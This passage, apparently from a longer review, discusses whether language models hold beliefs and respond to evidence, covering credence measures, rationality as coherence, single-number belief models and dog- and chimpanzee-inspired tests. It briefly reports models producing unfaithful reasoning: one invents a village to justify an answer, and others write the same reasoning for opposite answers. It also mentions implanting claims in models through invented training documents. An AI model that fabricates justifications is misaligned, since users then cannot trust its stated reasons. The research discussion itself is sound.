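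Further training is harder to classify, because it could either release an existing ability or create a new one. Igoe and colleagues' training brought the size of their model's updates much closer to what the outcomes justified, but it changed the model's weights and could have created a new ability. Their classifiers' skill at telling true hypotheses from false ones hardly carried over to a new kind of hypothesis, so the training seems more likely to have taught them about particular data than to have released a general ability. Therapy poses the same problem for Flores, because it might teach patients a skill they lacked.

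Her account also separates belief from pretense. Someone grading papers at home can keep imagining a tropical vacation while looking at the papers. Gemini may have been pretending in a similar way when it planned to answer as if "simulated" news were true. A researcher could test this by adding evidence against a claim while still asking the model to go along with it. The evidence should weaken the model's acceptance of the claim if the model believes it, but not if the model is pretending.

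### When a model can be irrational

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether standards of rationality apply to language models. No such standards apply to a toaster, so it is neither rational nor irrational. They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states can represent the world, and ask what would make some of those states beliefs. They answer that a belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, while there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't.

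On this view, a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. Its internal states serve their function whenever they help predict the text, even if the text is false. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new function, and the model may then have beliefs that ought to be consistent with one another. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument, since human raters reward what they think is true, whether or not it is.

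A model trained in both ways has to meet two standards that can conflict. They may have conflicted when Gemini rejected the date. Treating accounts of 2025 as fiction helps to predict text that ends in 2024, but it is an error for a model that is supposed to tell users the truth.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to calculate a model's credence, meaning how strongly it believes a claim. Suppose the prompt asks, "Is it the case that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889?" They add up the probabilities of every reply that agrees, such as "yes" or "sure", and do the same for every reply that disagrees. Then:

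credence = probability of agreeing ÷ (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

If the model gives 54% to agreeing, 6% to disagreeing and 40% to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 54 ÷ 60, or 90%. Phrases such as "I am quite sure" are left out so that researchers can check separately whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence.

The formula does not force credences to be consistent. A model could have a credence of 70% that the tower opened in 1889 and also 70% that it did not. Hofweber and colleagues explain what is wrong with this using an argument from the philosopher James Joyce, based on the Brier score. Here the score is the sum of the squared errors, which is 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58, whichever claim is true. Credences of 50% and 50% would score 0.50 either way. The inconsistent pair is therefore further from the truth in both cases, which gives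 any model that aims at truth a reason to avoid it.

They do not think that the rules for *changing* beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that cannot perceive anything. If they are right, the experiments on updating judge models by a standard that doesn't apply to them. But they also say that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a document in a prompt is much like testimony. They discuss changes that developers make by training or editing a model, so their argument applies better to the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 invented documents than to a model that reads one page and compares it with what it learned in training.

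Hofweber and colleagues say that the formula measures only "revealed belief", so it would fail for a model that lies. It would also mislead if a model answered "yes" because the document gave that date, without accepting that the date was correct.

Keeling and Street (2024) raise a more general doubt in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and argue that even if models do, existing methods may not measure them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that Keeling and Street object to methods like Hofweber and colleagues' because the probability of a word need not match confidence in the claim it expresses. Counting how often a model repeats an answer has a different problem, because the count depends on the temperature, which controls how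 random the output is. Halving the temperature turns a 60–40 split between two one-word answers into about 69–31, although the model has received no new evidence.

### Rationality without reasons

MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, takes rationality to be coherence among all of a person's attitudes, at one time and over time, rather than responsiveness to reasons. He thinks credences are enough to explain rationality, and that belief instead serves to keep track of what a person would accept as a reason. People need to know this about each other because they have to act together.

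He supports the distinction with an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Someone has stolen your phone from a room that contained one man and two women, and you read that men commit 98% of phone thefts. You may become very confident that the man took it, but you can't yet resent him, because you don't believe he did it. A suspicious bulge in his jacket could make you believe it, even if it left you less confident than the statistic would. If MacFarlane is right, no probability, however high, shows by itself that a model believes something.

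MacFarlane says that belief makes sense only for social reasoners and not for "a solitary AI". A chatbot is not solitary in the everyday sense, because it gives users reasons and responds to theirs. But giving reasons may not be enough for belief. MacFarlane describes a PayPal program that blocked his payment, and no one could tell him why. Programmers could have added a second stage that produced a justification after the decision, but it would have had no effect on the decision.

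Some of the models' explanations may be like that second stage. In Jeripity Venkata's study, models wrote nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers, and Llama 4 Maverick invented a village to support one answer. In the coin-toss experiments, by contrast, Qwen3.8-27B's answers followed its written counts even when the counts were wrong. A user could test whether a stated reason matters by refuting it and seeing whether the answer changes. When Sokol and colleagues pressed models to deny plain facts, the models tended to give way only when they ran out of rebuttals, so they were taking part in the exchange of reasons.

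MacFarlane's distinction also separates two kinds of experiment. Imran and colleagues test rationality in his sense by checking models against their own probabilities. Igoe and colleagues test something else by comparing models with real outcomes. The man who coherently believes that he is Superman would pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so even if MacFarlane is right about what "rationality" means, the question of whether models follow the evidence remains.

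MacFarlane and Flores also disagree about animals. MacFarlane thinks a dog may be rational but has no beliefs, because it doesn't give or ask for reasons. Flores would reject any account that denied beliefs to animals. Further experiments on language models could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the concept of belief is for.

### One number behind many answers

Another approach, interpretationism, is to ask whether attributing beliefs to a system predicts what it will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this without taking a position on what beliefs are. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case in separate prompts. Three were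 about how likely something was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number, *z*, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they used this equation:

log odds of choosing to act = *α* + *β* × log odds of *z*

*α* and *β* are fixed for each question, so only *z* varies between patients or games. *β* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. This *β* is unrelated to the β that Igoe and colleagues used to measure updates. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

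In the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. This makes stated probabilities look more useful than the results from small models suggested.

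The experiment shows that capable models' answers to different questions are closely related, but it doesn't test whether the models respond well to evidence. A model that accepted every document could have a perfectly consistent *z* that matched whatever it had just read. *z* also leaves out the weight of a belief, so two models with the same *z* could respond very differently to new evidence. Smolin and Wilder could extend their method by adding a contradicting document to each case and checking whether all 16 answers changed together and by the right amount.

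### Poor responsiveness or none

Most of the models in these experiments changed their answers by the wrong amount. A common defense is that people do too, so such errors don't rule out the ability to reason. For example, people neglect sample size, and Millière and Buckner cite research in which both people and models judged logical arguments partly by whether the conclusion was believable.

People make similar mistakes, which is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection from models, but it doesn't show that models respond to evidence. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce a human mistake without sharing the process behind it. The case that models respond to evidence has to rest on their successes, which vary in kind.

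| What a reasoner can get right | Result in a model's favor | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Moving in the right direction | All seven versions tested on biology moved toward supported hypotheses on average | Gemini often became surer that it was in a simulation after searching to find out |
| Moving by the right amount | Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always matched Bayes' rule on overlapping reports | Qwen3's updates on biology were several times too large |
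| Staying put when nothing relevant changes | Repeated information hardly affected estimates for hospital patients | A second copy of one user's table moved 13 models by 30 points on average |
| Using many kinds of evidence | GPT-4o responded both to the size of an error and to its own uncertainty | GPT-5.5 overlooked that two papers came from the same trial |

Reason-responsiveness therefore comes in degrees, and a model can be very responsive in one respect and only slightly responsive in another. Errors in the size of a response are the easiest to reconcile with responsiveness, just as a bathroom scale that reads 20% too high still responds to weight. If the scale's reading also changed whenever someone painted the wall, something besides weight would be affecting it. Similarly, the effects of repeated tables and irrelevant text about plant cells show that something besides evidence affects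 models' answers, but the same model can also respond to evidence.

A single minimum standard would hide these differences. Almost every model in these experiments would meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity, which requires reacting to only one sufficient reason. But the ability to react to an absurd drug dose evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to react to a copied report.

"No responsiveness" does describe some narrow combinations of model and question. For example, Llama 3.1 8B never revised a reported rate when Li and colleagues asked about the next hundred tosses, but it did when they asked about only the next toss.

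### Which belief is there to revise?

A model whose answer depends on how someone asks may not have a single belief that evidence could change. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers see unstable answers as an obstacle to attributing beliefs to models. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance but turn down a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any probability above one third, so the two answers seem to conflict.

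Smolin and Wilder offer a way to reconcile them. The model could have a single degree of belief but a higher threshold for betting than for following an instruction. For example, a model that is 60% confident would refuse a bet if it bets only above 70%, but would still follow an instruction to act on anything above 33%. Weaker models often did have higher thresholds for bets than for equivalent choices that were worded differently. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model.

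Different thresholds can't explain the coin-toss results. After the same summary of 64 tosses, Qwen3-32B's belief had the weight of 128 tosses when Li and colleagues asked about the next 100 tosses, but only 42 when they asked about the next toss. Their measure cancels out any general tendency to give answers too close to 50%, so a single belief should have had the same weight in both cases. Qwen3-32B may have had roughly one estimate, but how readily it would change that estimate depended on the question. This makes sense if models work out their estimate again from the text each time, as Li and colleagues propose.

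Some contradictions may come from the training text. DebateLab's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* traces them to a problem with combining opinions by majority. Suppose three authors agree that regulators should approve a drug only if it is both safe and effective.

| | Is it safe? | Is it effective? | Should regulators approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
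| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers are not. DebateLab, a group of computational philosophers, found in its experiments that models formed their initial judgments by combining the views in their training texts. The group then had the models write down what followed from their own judgments and trained them on what they wrote, which removed many of the contradictions. The models also needed this procedure to extend a newly learned belief to related claims. A set of conflicting answers can therefore be a starting point for revision, although here the revision required extra training.

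The belief that changes in these tests belongs to what researchers call an instance, which is the model together with the text in its context. If a web page persuades a model that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887, a new session will still start from 1889, because reading the page doesn't change the model's weights. Two instances that have read different pages can therefore hold different beliefs without inconsistency, as two people can.

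Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances differ when they have seen the same facts. They had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a given case. Answers from one instance still helped to predict the decisions of another, though usually less well than answers from the same instance. The weights therefore seem to give instances similar beliefs, which each one then develops in its own way. Treating instances separately removes the apparent conflict between sessions, but it doesn't help when instances with the same evidence give different answers to two wordings of a question.

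### Recognizing evidence or only varying with it

Melis and Monsó describe an animal's responsiveness as unreflective when it changes its belief because of evidence without thinking of the evidence *as* evidence, as when a gazelle at a waterhole hears a rustle in the bushes and runs. Reflective responsiveness requires the animal to identify something as evidence and assess it. A language model could therefore respond to reasons unreflectively without having any concept of a reason. Flores requires only unreflective responsiveness. She notes that McHugh's further condition, that people must recognize reasons, is about responsibility for beliefs, not about whether someone has them.

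Other philosophers require more than output that varies with the evidence. Millière and Buckner describe Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", under which a thinker makes an inference only by taking the premises to support the conclusion. Critics object that this would rule out unconscious reasoning and most reasoning by animals. But if such variation were enough, a thermometer would respond to reasons for believing that the room is warm.

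The philosopher Nicholas Shea's work suggests a standard between the two. He distinguishes processes that depend on particular contents from general procedures. A model that has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is using a content-specific process. A rule of logic is a general procedure because it works the same way whatever the premises are about. The attention head that promoted memorized capital cities looks content-specific, while a mechanism that discounted unreliable sources on every subject would be a general procedure.

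Animal research shows how to look for such generality. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), chimpanzees looked for hidden food and changed their choice when the new evidence was stronger than the old. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes another test, which used undercutting evidence. The chimpanzees heard something rattle in a box, which suggested food, and then saw the experimenter take out a stone. They switched to the other box, although nothing new pointed to it. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees weigh evidence reflectively. Schleihauf thinks people differ from chimpanzees in giving and asking for reasons, the practice MacFarlane ties to belief.

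Melis and Monsó also discuss dogs that stopped following a person's cues after that person misled them. The dogs still followed cues from someone new, which suggests that they distrusted the first person and had not just grown tired of the game.

A chimpanzee's choice shows that it used the evidence but leaves some doubt about whether the animal recognized it as evidence. Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they can readily write that a page looks like satire, but that assessment may not affect their answers. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents recognized the documents as untrustworthy but still kept most of the claims in them. Training text contains many examples of people assessing sources, so a model's fluent remarks about reliability are weak evidence that it is weighing the evidence at all.

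The experiment with dogs suggests a better test. A prompt could show a model two websites' answers to several questions whose answers it has memorized, such as the capitals of well-known countries. One site would often be wrong. The two sites would then give different dates of birth for an invented person. If the model favored the date from the more accurate site, it would be applying its assessment of the sites to a new subject, without having been told that either was unreliable. Adding a third site with no earlier answers would show whether the errors had made the model less likely to accept answers from any website.

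Success could still come from a learned habit of discounting sources that make mistakes. Hofmann would accept this habit as a way of handling undercutting evidence, but a defender of the Taking Condition would ask whether the model takes the errors to be a reason for distrust. The more sources and subjects the habit covers, the harder it is to say what difference taking the errors as a reason would make to the model's answers.
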